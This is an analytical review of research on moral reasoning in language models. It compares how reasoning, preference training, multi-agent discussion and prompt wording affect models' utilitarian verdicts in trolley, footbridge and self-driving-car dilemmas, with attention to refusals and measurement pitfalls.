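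However, the equations do not identify emotion or deliberation. Ludwig and colleagues caution that *D* can reflect deliberate use of a moral principle as well as an aversion to harm. Counting a language model's refusals to answer as rejections can also make the model look more deontological. If the model in the first row declines to answer 30% of the time in both kinds of story, its rejection rates become 93% and 58%, so *U* drops to 0.35 and *D* rises to about 0.89.

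A related method adds a third quantity, a general preference for doing nothing. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) used it in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, where six models rated dilemmas alone and then in discussion with one or two copies of themselves. All six rated directly harming one person to benefit others as more acceptable in groups, as people do. An earlier study attributed the change in people entirely to greater sensitivity to consequences. In the models, it came with weaker sensitivity to moral norms or with greater impartiality, depending on the model. The same shift in verdicts can therefore have different components in people and models, and recording only the verdicts would not reveal this.

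### Kahane's objection to the utilitarian label

Guy Kahane and his collaborators doubt that endorsing a sacrifice is much evidence of a utilitarian outlook. This doubt is separate from Kahane's earlier one about which verdicts come from slow thinking. *Sidetracked by trolleys* defines the core of a utilitarian outlook as the aim of promoting everyone's good impartially. Rejecting a rule against killing follows from that aim in some cases, but an egoist may reject the rule too.

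Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) tested the connection in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*. In their first study, 194 Americans judged four dilemmas, including the footbridge. Those who endorsed more sacrifices scored higher on a measure of psychopathy (*r* = 0.29) and were more lenient about misconduct at work, such as an executive padding an expense account (*r* = 0.25). Each correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation, so other factors explain most of the difference between people who endorse sacrifices and those who don't. More importantly, across their studies, endorsing sacrifices was not associated with greater impartial concern for others, such as willingness to give money to distant strangers. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* therefore treats willingness to harm and impartial concern as two separate dimensions.

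Process dissociation answers only part of this objection. Someone who merely minds killing less should have a low *D* but not a high *U*, yet even a high *U* shows sensitivity to numbers only in cases of this kind. A model that sacrifices one stranger to save five may still favour its user's family over a larger number of foreigners, so researchers have to ask about those cases as well. Keshmirian and colleagues did so with the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which has separate questions on impartial concern and on harming people for a greater good.

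### Short and long chains in a single network

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, model people as something like language models. On their theory, people act by completing a pattern, in effect answering the question "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" They follow two kinds of norm. Implicit norms come from long repetition, are hard to put into words, and in the theory are stored in the network's weights. Explicit norms are rules that people can state, and they affect an action only when the person has them in mind, much as an instruction affects a language model while it is in the prompt.

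In the theory, the same network produces intuitive and deliberate judgments. An intuitive judgment is an immediate reply or a short chain of thought, and a deliberate one is a long chain. Rehearsing digits disturbs deliberation by repeatedly interrupting the chain, but an implicit norm can produce an answer before the interruption matters. Leibo and colleagues cite a 2007 experiment in which cognitive load removed people's rationalisations but left their moral judgments in place.

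They explain conflict in a similar way. When a network gives substantial probability to two incompatible continuations, the next step is uncertain, and a person experiences this uncertainty as being torn. Entropy measures it. For a choice between yes and no, entropy is 1 bit when each has probability 0.5 and about 0.29 bits when one has probability 0.95. On this view, writing a long chain of reasoning is a learned habit for getting from an uncertain state to a single defensible answer.

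This is probably the most natural account of how a language model could show dual-process effects, since a model uses the same weights for short and long replies. On this account, a verdict that changes with the length of the chain shows a difference between two ways of using one network, not two systems inside it. The theory also doesn't predict that long chains will favour the greater number. Leibo and colleagues expect strongly held implicit norms to resist argument, and they describe chains that become more biased as they grow, because the person is reasoning towards a conclusion that suits their identity. The effects of brain damage that Greene relies on are also harder to explain with a single network, unless damage to different parts of it impairs different considerations.

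Researchers differ on which of a model's answers count as System 1 and which as System 2, the popular names for the two processes. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook for engineers, Roitman (2026) counts all token-by-token writing as System 2 and keeps System 1 for models that decide in one or a few passes. A paragraph written with thinking mode off is therefore slow for Roitman, while Leibo and colleagues would treat it as fast or slow depending on its length. A one-token verdict is the safest baseline because it is fast on either view.

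### What would count as a dual-process signature

Greene's theory makes a more specific prediction than that of Leibo and colleagues, because it says which way reflection should push. The human effects are so small that their size is a poor standard for models. The direction of an effect, and the kinds of dilemma in which it appears, are more informative. The following patterns would count as dual-process signatures in a language model:

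- Reasoning before the verdict makes utilitarian verdicts more common in conflict dilemmas, but has little effect where the rule against harming and the number of lives favour the same answer.
- The shift is larger than the one produced by equally long writing about something else, and it does not come from non-answers turning into verdicts.
- Verdicts are less certain in conflict dilemmas than in matched stories without a conflict, even when the model rejects the sacrifice.
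- Cutting the reasoning short lowers *U* and leaves *D* about the same, while a more vivid description of the victim's suffering raises *D* and leaves *U* about the same. A single process that weighs everything together would be least likely to produce this pattern.

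## Does reasoning before the verdict make models save the greater number?

Language models choose to save the larger of two groups more often when they reason before choosing than when they choose first and explain afterwards. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) found that models saved the larger group 79% of the time when they reasoned first and 64% when they chose first, averaged over dozens of models. In people, reflection shifts verdicts by a few percentage points at most. Oddly, the reasons the models wrote before choosing focused less on consequences than those they wrote afterwards.

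### The self-driving-car dilemmas

In every dilemma, the brakes of a self-driving car fail, the car is about to kill one of two groups, and the model must decide which group to save. Samway and colleagues wrote 640 of these dilemmas, based on the Moral Machine, a website that collected over 40 million such choices from the public. They varied the people's sex, age, fitness and social status (the groups include doctors, executives, criminals and homeless people) and put between one and five people in each group. In 320 of the dilemmas, one group is larger.

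The models answered in two formats. In one, they wrote their thinking under the heading "Scratchpad" and then gave a letter, A or B, under "Decision". In the other, they gave the letter first. Samway and colleagues renamed the "Scratchpad" heading "Reasoning" in the verdict-first format because, when they only swapped the headings, the models overwhelmingly still wrote the scratchpad first. The two prompts therefore differ by a word as well as in their order, but there is no obvious reason why that word would lead the models to favour larger groups.

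If a model refused or ignored the format, the researchers asked again, up to ten times. Most models needed fewer than two attempts on average, and many of the failures were formatting errors. But retrying hides non-answers, so the results show the models' choices and stated reasons but not how willing they were to answer. The experiment also lacks a control in which models write irrelevant text of the same length before choosing, so the extra text could account for part of the rise.

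### How the researchers scored verdicts and reasons

The verdict score, UTILITY, is the share of the 320 dilemmas with unequal groups in which a model saves the larger group. A model that always saves the larger group scores 1, and one that ignores group size should score about 0.5.

To score the reasons, Samway and colleagues first read about 100 replies and listed sixteen rationales. They classed eight as consequentialist, meaning they appeal to outcomes, and eight as deontological.

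| Consequentialist | Deontological |
|---|---|
| Save the most lives | Treat everyone as morally equal |
| Save those with longer to live | Save the vulnerable |
| Save those who will contribute most to society | Save the disadvantaged |
| Save those who have contributed most already | Choose at random |
| Save those with the most dependents | Follow the law |
| Save the strong, who are likelier to survive | Put the innocent before wrongdoers |
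| Save those who would inspire others | Put humans before animals |
| Save the weaker, so that everyone may survive | Consider the welfare of animals |

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then read each piece of reasoning and listed the rationales in it, starting with the most relevant. The first rationale counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3, and so on. If *C*, *D* and *O* are the weighted totals of consequentialist, deontological and other rationales, then

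CDGAP = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D* + *O*).

The score runs from −1, when every reason is deontological, to +1, when every reason is consequentialist. For example, a reply whose main reason is the number of lives and whose second reason is equality has *C* = 1 and *D* = 1/2, for a score of 0.33.

Two graduate students checked the judge model's labels against their own. Agreement was good (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect), but one student rated 64 replies and the other only eight. All the replies came from the reason-first format, so nobody tested the judge on explanations written after a verdict, which are half of the comparison.

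### More lives saved, with fewer appeals to consequences

These are the averages over all the models:

| | Verdict first | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| UTILITY | 0.641 | 0.792 |
| CDGAP, all dilemmas | 0.230 | 0.052 |
| CDGAP, groups differing in age | 0.576 | 0.364 |
| CDGAP, fitness | 0.243 | 0.028 |
| CDGAP, social status | 0.103 | −0.042 |
| CDGAP, sex | −0.003 | −0.143 |

UTILITY rose by 14 to 17 points in each of the four categories. The reasons models wrote before a verdict were about evenly divided between deontological and consequentialist principles, at 0.052, which is slightly on the consequentialist side of zero. Reasons written after the verdict leaned towards consequences. Samway and colleagues conclude that chains of thought tend to favour deontological principles, which is too strong given the near-even split.

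Models save more people even though they talk less about outcomes, partly because "consequentialist" covers much more than counting lives. Suppose the car can save either one doctor or five criminals. A model that saves the doctor because doctors benefit society has given a consequentialist reason for saving fewer people. If it saves the five because every life has equal worth, it has saved more people for a reason classified as deontological.

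The correlations fit this explanation. Models that appealed more often to "Egalitarianism", the researchers' label for treating everyone as morally equal, tended to save the larger group more often. Equality alone doesn't require counting lives, and some philosophers think the fairest response is to toss a coin. But if a model disregards who the people are, the groups often differ only in size. Equal concern for everyone is also central to utilitarianism, as Kahane and his collaborators define it, so classing it as deontological is bound to produce some odd results. Across models, Samway and colleagues found no strong correlation between UTILITY and CDGAP.

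The two scores also come from different sets of dilemmas. UTILITY uses only the 320 unequal ones, while CDGAP uses all 640, including many in which counting lives cannot decide between the options. In an invented example, CDGAP could stay at 0.40 in the unequal dilemmas and fall from 0.06 to about −0.30 in the equal ones. The overall average would then drop from 0.23 to 0.05, as observed, with no change in the reasons models give in the unequal dilemmas.

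Every model gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size than when they were equal, a difference that a single average for a model's moral outlook conceals. The difference was larger in models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, which tended to give more consequentialist reasons in unequal dilemmas (*r* = 0.43) and more deontological ones in equal dilemmas (*r* = −0.63).

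Samway and colleagues suggest that a model that has to choose at once relies on associations it learned in training, such as between certain kinds of people and social worth, and then writes a consequentialist justification for its choice. This is plausible, and it would explain why the justifications mention contributions to society. But the data don't rule out a simpler possibility, that reasoning makes the choices less erratic.

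A model with a habit of answering "A" will save the larger group about half the time, whatever its values are. Samway and colleagues measured how often each model chose the same group after they swapped the two options, and in the reason-first format this consistency was highly correlated with UTILITY. Suppose a model follows the numbers in a share *s* of the dilemmas and otherwise chooses without regard to size. Then

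UTILITY = *s* + (1 − *s*)/2,

so the rise from 0.641 to 0.792 would mean that *s* went from 28% to 58%. On this account, the models did not come to value numbers over some competing principle. They just applied the same preference for saving more people in twice as many cases. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need to check whether the verdict-first errors follow the position of the options or the kinds of people in them.

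### Reasoning-trained models compared with ordinary ones

Samway and colleagues also compared six models trained to reason at length with their closest ordinary counterparts. The ordinary models answered in the reason-first format, in which they were prompted to reason before choosing, so both models in each pair reasoned first.

| Ordinary model → reasoning-trained model | UTILITY | CDGAP |
|---|---|---|
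| Llama 3.1 8B → R1 Llama 8B | 0.58 → 0.87 | −0.08 → 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B → R1 Llama 70B | 0.74 → 0.99 | −0.12 → −0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B → QwQ 32B | 0.77 → 0.93 | −0.09 → 0.18 |
| Qwen 3 32B, thinking off → on | 0.95 → 1.00 | −0.23 → −0.01 |
| Qwen 3 30B, thinking off → on | 0.92 → 0.94 | −0.04 → 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.09 → 0.05 |

UTILITY rose in all six pairs, by an average of 13 points, and CDGAP rose in five. More reasoning came with more consequentialist reasons here, whereas reasoning before the verdict had the opposite effect. The kind of reasons a model writes is evidently a poor predictor of whether it will save more people.

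Six pairs can support a claim about the direction of the effect but give only a rough estimate of its size. The rise in UTILITY is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.043), with a 95% interval from about 1 to 26 points. Without the smaller Llama pair, it would no longer be significant. In three pairs the ordinary model already saved the larger group at least 92% of the time, which left little room for an increase.

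The pairs are not independent either. The two R1 Llama models learned by imitating reasoning that DeepSeek R1 had written, and the other three pairs come from Alibaba's Qwen family, so the table covers two developers' methods. The two Llama models also gained the most, which complicates the researchers' suggestion that reinforcement learning strengthens the ability to weigh numbers, because these models learned from R1's examples rather than from reinforcement learning of their own.

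The models also differed in temperature, the setting that controls how randomly each token is picked. The ordinary models ran at 1.0 and the reasoning-trained ones at 0.6, as their developers recommend. A lower temperature makes the more likely option even more likely. If a model chose the larger group with probability 0.77 in a one-token answer at temperature 1.0, lowering the temperature to 0.6 would raise that to 0.88 without any change in the model. The reasoning-trained models write many tokens before they choose, so the effect on them is harder to predict, but it could account for some of the gains.

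### Preference training

Developers often finish training a model on pairs of replies in which a person or another model has judged one reply to be better. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, makes the better reply more likely and the other less likely. This training could teach a model which moral verdicts people like, or only which style of argument they like.

Samway and colleagues compared models before and after this stage. Their most careful test compared Tülu 2 13B with twelve versions of it trained on different sets of preferences. The original had a UTILITY of 0.57, and the twelve versions ranged from 0.55 to 0.66, with an average gain of only 2.5 points. Training on HH-RLHF, a set of people's judgments of which replies are more helpful and harmless, left UTILITY at 0.57.

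The reasons changed more than the verdicts. CDGAP rose in eleven of the twelve versions, by as much as 0.24 in the one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' replies. In four other models, UTILITY rose by 4 to 13 points, but CDGAP fell in three of them. Preference training seems to make models slightly more likely to save the greater number, or at least no less likely, but its effect on the reasons depends on the data and the model. The preference datasets changed the Tülu verdicts much less than reasoning first changed the average model's.

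### Choosing whom to save is not choosing to harm

None of this tests whether reasoning overcomes a rule against harming. In the car dilemmas, someone dies whichever option the model picks. Everyone is in danger before the model intervenes, and nobody's body is used to save the others. Someone who would never push a stranger off a footbridge can steer towards the smaller group without contradiction, and many philosophers who reject utilitarianism would agree that the car should do so. Saving the greater number here is utilitarian only in the limited sense that it follows the count of lives.

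In these dilemmas, the number of people saved competes with who they are, such as a child on one side and two elderly men on the other. If reasoning weakens a model's tendency to rank people by age or status, UTILITY will go up. Greene's theory concerns a different factor, an aversion to harming someone, and predicts that reflection matters most where that aversion is strong. The 15-point rise occurred in dilemmas that have little to trigger such an aversion. Researchers who find that reasoning makes a model more willing to push the stranger will therefore have to show that the model isn't simply counting more reliably, as it does here. The trolley and footbridge results for OpenAI's models bear more directly on Greene's prediction.

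Reasoning doesn't commit a model firmly to saving the larger number. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, to choose between groups of one to ten people. The groups differed in sex, age, wealth, nationality or handedness. They ran each model with and without reasoning and added short cues to the prompt, such as a remark that the user would prefer to save the young. On average, a cue moved the choices by 15 percentage points, compared with about one point when the same prompt was repeated without a cue.

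Reasoning made the models less responsive to the user's preferences and to emotional appeals, but much more responsive to three examples in which a particular group is chosen despite being smaller. Reasoning may help a model spot the pattern in the examples and treat it as an instruction. If so, reasoning favours the larger group when the prompt gives no other guidance, but can favour the smaller group when the prompt does.

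### Discussion among several models

Reflection can also happen through discussion. Haidt thought that people change their moral views mainly through one another's arguments, and Keshmirian and colleagues tested something similar by having copies of a language model discuss dilemmas that involve harming someone. In one, a doctor knows that a patient plans to infect others with a deadly disease, but the doctor has no legal way to stop the patient. In the "personal" version, the doctor considers poisoning the patient, and in the "impersonal" version, pressing a hospital override that would end the patient's life automatically.

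In the solo condition, a model wrote a detailed argument and then rated how acceptable the act was, from 1 to 7. In the group condition, two or three copies of a model discussed the case for six rounds. Their instructions were to work towards a consensus, change their view if the arguments warranted it and end every contribution with a rating. Afterwards each copy wrote a private argument and gave a final rating. The six models were GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and two reasoning-trained models, Qwen 3 and QwQ. Invalid ratings made up less than 3% of the data, too few to explain much of the result.

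The solo models also reasoned before giving a rating, so the experiment compares some reasoning with much more of it, in the form of a conversation. Keshmirian and colleagues found that discussion shifted ratings of personal dilemmas by 0.64 log-odds, which multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.9. If a model working alone rated 30% of these acts above the midpoint, it would rate about 45% above it after discussion. For impersonal dilemmas the shift was −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Gemma 3 showed the largest shift (1.65) and GPT-4.1 the smallest (0.57), which appeared only in groups of more than two.

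A shift confined to the cases with the most direct harm looks like what Greene's theory would predict if discussion helped the models override an aversion. One of the published transcripts suggests that the models instead raise their ratings in response to each other. In it, two copies discuss a parent in wartime who must hand over one child for lethal experiments or lose both. Their ratings rise from 2 to 3, 4 and then 5, although the number of children at stake never changes and the first contribution already mentions that choosing one child could save the other. In the later contributions, the copies add points about coercion and "moral resilience", praise the previous contribution and cite its higher rating as grounds for raising their own.

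A single transcript is weak evidence, but other results also indicate that the effect depends on which models are paired. In a study by Keshmirian and colleagues, pairs of identical models became more utilitarian (a shift of +0.29), while pairs of different models became less so (−0.30). If longer reflection were enough to make a model more utilitarian, the mixed pairs should have become more utilitarian too.

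The researchers also instructed some copies to reason as deontologists and others as utilitarians. Pairs of deontological copies drifted towards utilitarian ratings (+0.38), and mixed pairs drifted away from them (−0.32). Simple polarisation would have made the deontological pairs more deontological, because like-minded participants would push each other further in the direction they already favoured.

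People also become more utilitarian in groups, but perhaps not in the same way. Keshmirian had earlier studied human groups with Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami. According to the study's highlights in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), discussion changed groups' shared verdicts but not their members' individual judgments. Members consented to group decisions they didn't necessarily accept themselves, and they felt less stressed than people who judged alone. In the models, the private ratings shifted as well as the shared ones, but the prompt for the private rating included the whole discussion. A model has no separate memory of its original opinion to return to, and after several pages of rising ratings, another high one is a likely continuation.

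Human groups seem to shift because they become more sensitive to consequences, but Keshmirian and colleagues give explanations that vary across the six models. They describe Gemma 3 as more utilitarian only when the act stays within moral norms, Llama 3.3 as favouring the best overall outcome even when achieving it breaks those norms, and Qwen 3 and QwQ as more willing to act. Qwen 2.5 hardly changed outside the personal dilemmas.

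These profiles are less certain than the shift itself. In the first version of the paper, Keshmirian and colleagues described GPT-4.1 as a mostly deontological model that makes exceptions when the benefits are large. On their later conference poster, they described it as an impartial utilitarian. They also reported in the first version that groups of Llama 3.3 grew more accepting of some acts with the worst overall outcomes, which no utilitarian would endorse. The researchers could not identify what in the discussions caused the shift. Features of an argument that make people more utilitarian, such as how abstract or emotional it is, did not have that effect on the models.

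Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction can strengthen a model's individual biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences, and that these effects do not grow in proportion to the number of participants. The ratings from pairs and trios therefore can't be extrapolated to larger groups, such as a hundred copies of the same model.

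## Are reasoning-trained models more utilitarian in the trolley and footbridge cases?

In the switch case, OpenAI's reasoning-trained models are no more utilitarian than its ordinary ones, since nearly all models of both kinds endorse pulling the lever once the question is clear. In the footbridge case, the reasoning-trained models endorse pushing more often than GPT-4o, an ordinary model that almost never does. The gap ranges from a few percentage points to about seventy, depending on the wording of the question.

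### The report of a utilitarian turn

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, a small reasoning-trained model from September 2024. Their prompt for the switch case began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" They told the model to answer only yes or no and to say how many people would die, to check that it had understood the case. The footbridge prompt followed the same pattern. They sent each prompt to each model 1,000 times at the default settings.

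| | Yes | No | Other | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Switch, o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge, o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

"Yes" is the utilitarian verdict. "Other" (replies that discuss the dilemma without choosing) and "refusal" (replies such as "I'm afraid I cannot help with this") are both non-answers.

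Pfeffer and colleagues call this "utilitarian turn" clear evidence of a systematic shift in ethical stance. They ask whether models with better logic are more open to utilitarian arithmetic because individual rights are harder to quantify. They also ask whether the developers introduced their own ethical views. They acknowledge that they used one prompt per dilemma and one company's models, and present the paper as a call for more research.

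The two models certainly differed on this prompt. Even if all of GPT-4o's non-answers had been yes and all of o1-mini's had been no, the gap would have been about 30 points in the switch case and 29 in the footbridge case. The cause is much less certain. A thousand replies are enough to measure one model precisely, but the comparison includes only one reasoning-trained model and one ordinary one, and they differ in more than reasoning.

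Neither model matched people very well. Pfeffer and colleagues describe GPT-4o's divided answers to the switch case as similar to human survey results, but 81% of respondents in Awad and colleagues' 42-country study accepted that sacrifice, compared with 57% of GPT-4o's clear answers. In the footbridge case, about half of those respondents accepted the push, while none of GPT-4o's replies and two thirds of o1-mini's clear answers did.

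### The same prompt in 2026

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment in March 2026 with the same prompts and the same version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, so he used its closest successor, o3-mini. He also added o3, a larger reasoning-trained model, and GPT-4o-mini, a small ordinary model that had been available to Pfeffer and colleagues. Each model again answered each prompt 1,000 times.

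| | Yes | No | Non-answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 30.3% | 20.7% | 49.0% |
| Switch, GPT-4o-mini | 99.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Switch, o3-mini | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Switch, o3 | 87.2% | 0.0% | 12.8% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0.1% | 96.1% | 3.8% |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7.7% | 92.3% | 0.0% |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 3.4% | 8.1% | 88.5% |
| Footbridge, o3 | 10.2% | 37.1% | 52.7% |

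In the switch case, GPT-4o again had a far lower rate of yes answers than the reasoning-trained models. But GPT-4o-mini, which also had no reasoning training, matched o1-mini's rate, so comparing only those two models would have shown no increase in utilitarian answers in this case.

In the footbridge case, o3-mini endorsed the push in 3.4% of replies, against 40.1% for o1-mini. But o3-mini gave a verdict in only 115 of its 1,000 replies, so the lower rate may not mean that it is less utilitarian. Had it given a verdict in every reply, its utilitarian rate could have been anywhere from 3% to 92%. Pfeffer and colleagues had already suspected that content restrictions caused o1-mini's refusals. Himmelreich found 28 replies in their data in which o1-mini treated the footbridge question as a real crisis and directed the user to mental health services.

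Whether a reply counts as a refusal or as evasive depends partly on convention. Many of GPT-4o's replies to the switch question open with an apology and then discuss the dilemma for several sentences. Himmelreich followed Pfeffer and colleagues in counting these as "other". Counting them as refusals instead raised GPT-4o's refusal rate from 13.7% to 43.6% and left the yes and no rates unchanged. The combined rate of refusals and "other" replies is therefore more reliable than either rate alone.

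### Rewording the switch case

Himmelreich then varied the prompt, with 100 replies for each model and wording. One version swapped "Yes or No" for "No or Yes", in case the model favoured whichever option came first. Another described the trolley, the tracks and the lever instead of relying on the name of the problem. A third replaced "Should I pull the lever?" with the impersonal "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" The supplement to the paper reports further versions. GPT-4o's answers varied enormously:

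| Wording of the switch case | Yes | No | Non-answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| Original, "No or Yes" | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| Case described | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Case described, "No or Yes" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| "Is it morally permissible…?" | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| "Should you…?" | 38% | 59% | 3% |

On these wordings, o3-mini answered yes every time, o3 between 86% and 98% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini between 88% and 100%. When o3 did not answer yes, it nearly always gave no verdict. So the shift that Pfeffer and colleagues reported for the switch case disappears for the same version of GPT-4o once the prompt explains the case.

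Himmelreich concludes that GPT-4o's low score reflected safety refusals triggered by the advice-seeking "Should I…?", and that reasoning training makes answers more decisive, not more utilitarian. His data support the claim about advice-seeking less well than the rest of this conclusion. The prompt that described the case also asked "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o answered it every time, so asking for advice can't be enough to cause the refusals. GPT-4o may have refused because the prompt asked for advice about a case without describing it. Some of its evasive replies asked which version of the problem the user meant. The request for a death count may also have triggered some refusals, since the described and impersonal prompts left it out.

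Refusals don't explain everything either. When asked what it should do itself, GPT-4o rarely evaded the question, but it answered "no" more often than "yes". If refusals had only been hiding a settled utilitarian verdict, it would have answered "yes". GPT-4o had either no stable verdict on the named problem or a different one for itself than for people in general.

Another version asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?", where "yes" meant leaving the lever alone. GPT-4o-mini still answered "yes" in 91% of replies. Its near-perfect utilitarian score on the original prompt therefore partly reflects a tendency to answer "yes" to questions about pulling the lever, which makes it a poor counterexample to the idea of a utilitarian turn. GPT-4o is a better counterexample because it endorsed pulling the lever every time in the described case, whichever option came first. The reasoning-trained models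 handled the negation correctly. o3-mini switched to "no" in all 100 replies and o3 in 89, and nearly all of o3's other replies were non-answers.

### Rewording the footbridge case

The footbridge results are less tidy. Each cell gives yes, no and non-answers, in per cent:

| | Original | "No or Yes" | Case described | "Is it morally permissible…?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 / 97 / 3 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
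| GPT-4o-mini | 7 / 93 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 92 / 8 / 0 |
| o3-mini | 2 / 12 / 86 | 2 / 46 / 52 | 71 / 29 / 0 | 53 / 47 / 0 |
| o3 | 5 / 40 / 55 | 6 / 66 / 28 | 43 / 27 / 30 | 9 / 88 / 3 |

Describing the case had no effect on GPT-4o, which rejected the push every time, but it raised the utilitarian share from 2% to 71% in o3-mini and from 5% to 43% in o3. Even if all of o3's remaining refusals are counted as "no", the reasoning-trained models were at least 43 points more utilitarian than either ordinary model on this wording. Most of that difference was hidden by refusals under the original prompt. This part of Pfeffer and colleagues' claim therefore holds, and the difference on the described case is larger than the one they found.

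Reasoning-trained models are not more utilitarian under every wording. When asked whether pushing is permissible, o3 answered no in 88% of replies. GPT-4o-mini, which has no reasoning training, answered yes in 92%, the highest utilitarian rate any of the four models reached in the footbridge case. A habit of answering yes does not fully explain this, because GPT-4o-mini rejected the push in at least 93% of replies when the question was "Should I…?" It may be treating "permissible" as a weaker standard than "should", as people often do.

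The answers from o3 go the other way, which is odd because anything a person ought to do is also permissible. A consistent respondent should say "permissible" at least as often as "you should". But the permissibility prompt also only named the dilemma instead of describing it, and a name may lead a model to recall the textbook answer, which is usually no for the footbridge case. Himmelreich did not test a prompt that both described the case and asked whether the act is permissible, so we can't tell from his results which change mattered.

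The verdicts that replaced refusals also depended on how the prompt changed. Swapping the order of the options cut o3-mini's refusals from 86% to 52%, and all of the extra verdicts were "no". Describing the case eliminated the refusals, and most of the extra verdicts were "yes". So there is no fixed verdict behind a refusal for a researcher to infer.

Given full descriptions of both cases, GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever in 100 of 100 replies and pushing in none, a sharper distinction than people make. Himmelreich suggests that the models default to utilitarian answers regardless of the features of the case. That fits their answers to the switch case, but not the difference between the two cases.

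### Size and training as rival explanations

Two of Himmelreich's models are small ("mini") and two are larger, with one reasoning-trained model of each size. This allows a rough check on whether reasoning training or size better predicts the verdicts on the footbridge case:

| Utilitarian share, footbridge | Ordinary | Reasoning-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Case described, larger model | 0% | 43% |
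| Case described, small model | 0% | 71% |
| "Permissible", larger model | 0% | 9% |
| "Permissible", small model | 92% | 53% |

Reasoning training predicts the models' answers to the described case well. Model size predicts them better when the question is about permissibility, and on that question the small reasoning-trained model is less utilitarian than the other small models.

Size also matters in other dilemmas. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested many models on self-driving-car dilemmas and found that the full o1 followed much the same pattern as GPT-4o. The smaller o1-mini was an outlier, with an extremely strong preference for saving the larger group. Both o1 models reason before they answer, so reasoning can't explain the difference between them, and the paper suggests that model size does. Pfeffer and colleagues used o1-mini to represent reasoning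 models, so they might have found a smaller shift with the full o1.

None of these pairs consists of the same model before and after reasoning training. Samway and colleagues compared six pairs that come closer to this, and the reasoning-trained models saved the larger group more often. However, the dilemmas were about cars and didn't involve pushing anyone.

Some models were strongly utilitarian before reasoning-trained models existed. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim gave trolley-type cases to several GPT models as a test of legal decision-making. They describe GPT-4, which has no reasoning training, as "outright utilitarian" and report that it essentially ignored an instruction to decide on deontological grounds. GPT-3.5, an older model, often refused to decide. GPT-4o, which came after GPT-4, was much more hesitant on Pfeffer and colleagues' prompt, so any shift toward utilitarian answers in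 OpenAI's models was not a steady one that began with o1.

### A different answer nine days later

Himmelreich collected his main data on 5 March 2026 and tested the rewordings on 14 March. In the second session he also repeated the original switch prompt on the same version of GPT-4o, and the share of yes answers had fallen from 30% to 14%.

Sampling error does not explain this result, because if the true rate had still been 30%, about 95% of 100-reply samples would have given a rate between 21% and 39%. The rate was also stable within the first session, staying between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter. Most likely, OpenAI changed something around the model, such as its safety filters, without changing the model's weights or version name. OpenAI's software returns a code that identifies the system configuration behind each reply. Himmelreich did not record it, but he recommends that later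 researchers do.

The main change was that GPT-4o answered less often, with non-answers rising from 49% to 69%. Among clear answers, the utilitarian share was 57% in Pfeffer and colleagues' data, 59% on 5 March and 45% on 14 March. The last figure is based on only 31 replies, so it is compatible with no change.

The drift weakens comparisons between studies, but not Himmelreich's comparison between wordings, which were all tested in the second session. If two teams test two models in different months and find a gap of 16 points, changes in the software around one model could account for all of it. Wording can distort these comparisons as much as timing. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT two weeks after its release whether to sacrifice one person to save five. It argued sometimes for the sacrifice and sometimes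 against it, in reply to prompts that differed only in phrasing.

### Models tested in 2026

The OpenAI models in this dispute date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. Later models almost all agree about the switch case. All five models in Madur's comparison, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged it permissible to pull the lever. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) also reports near-universal agreement on its trolley dilemma, and finds that models' decisions varied more by dilemma than by model. In early 2025, *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* found that seven of the eight favoured pulling the lever and the other declined to choose. Because nearly every model gives the same answer, the switch case can't reveal any effect of reasoning training.

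The models labelled their switch verdicts "utilitarian", but did not always give utilitarian reasons. GPT-5.5 noted that, unlike the victims in some other trolley cases, the lone worker is not directly a means to saving the others. That is the traditional deontological reason for permitting the switch.

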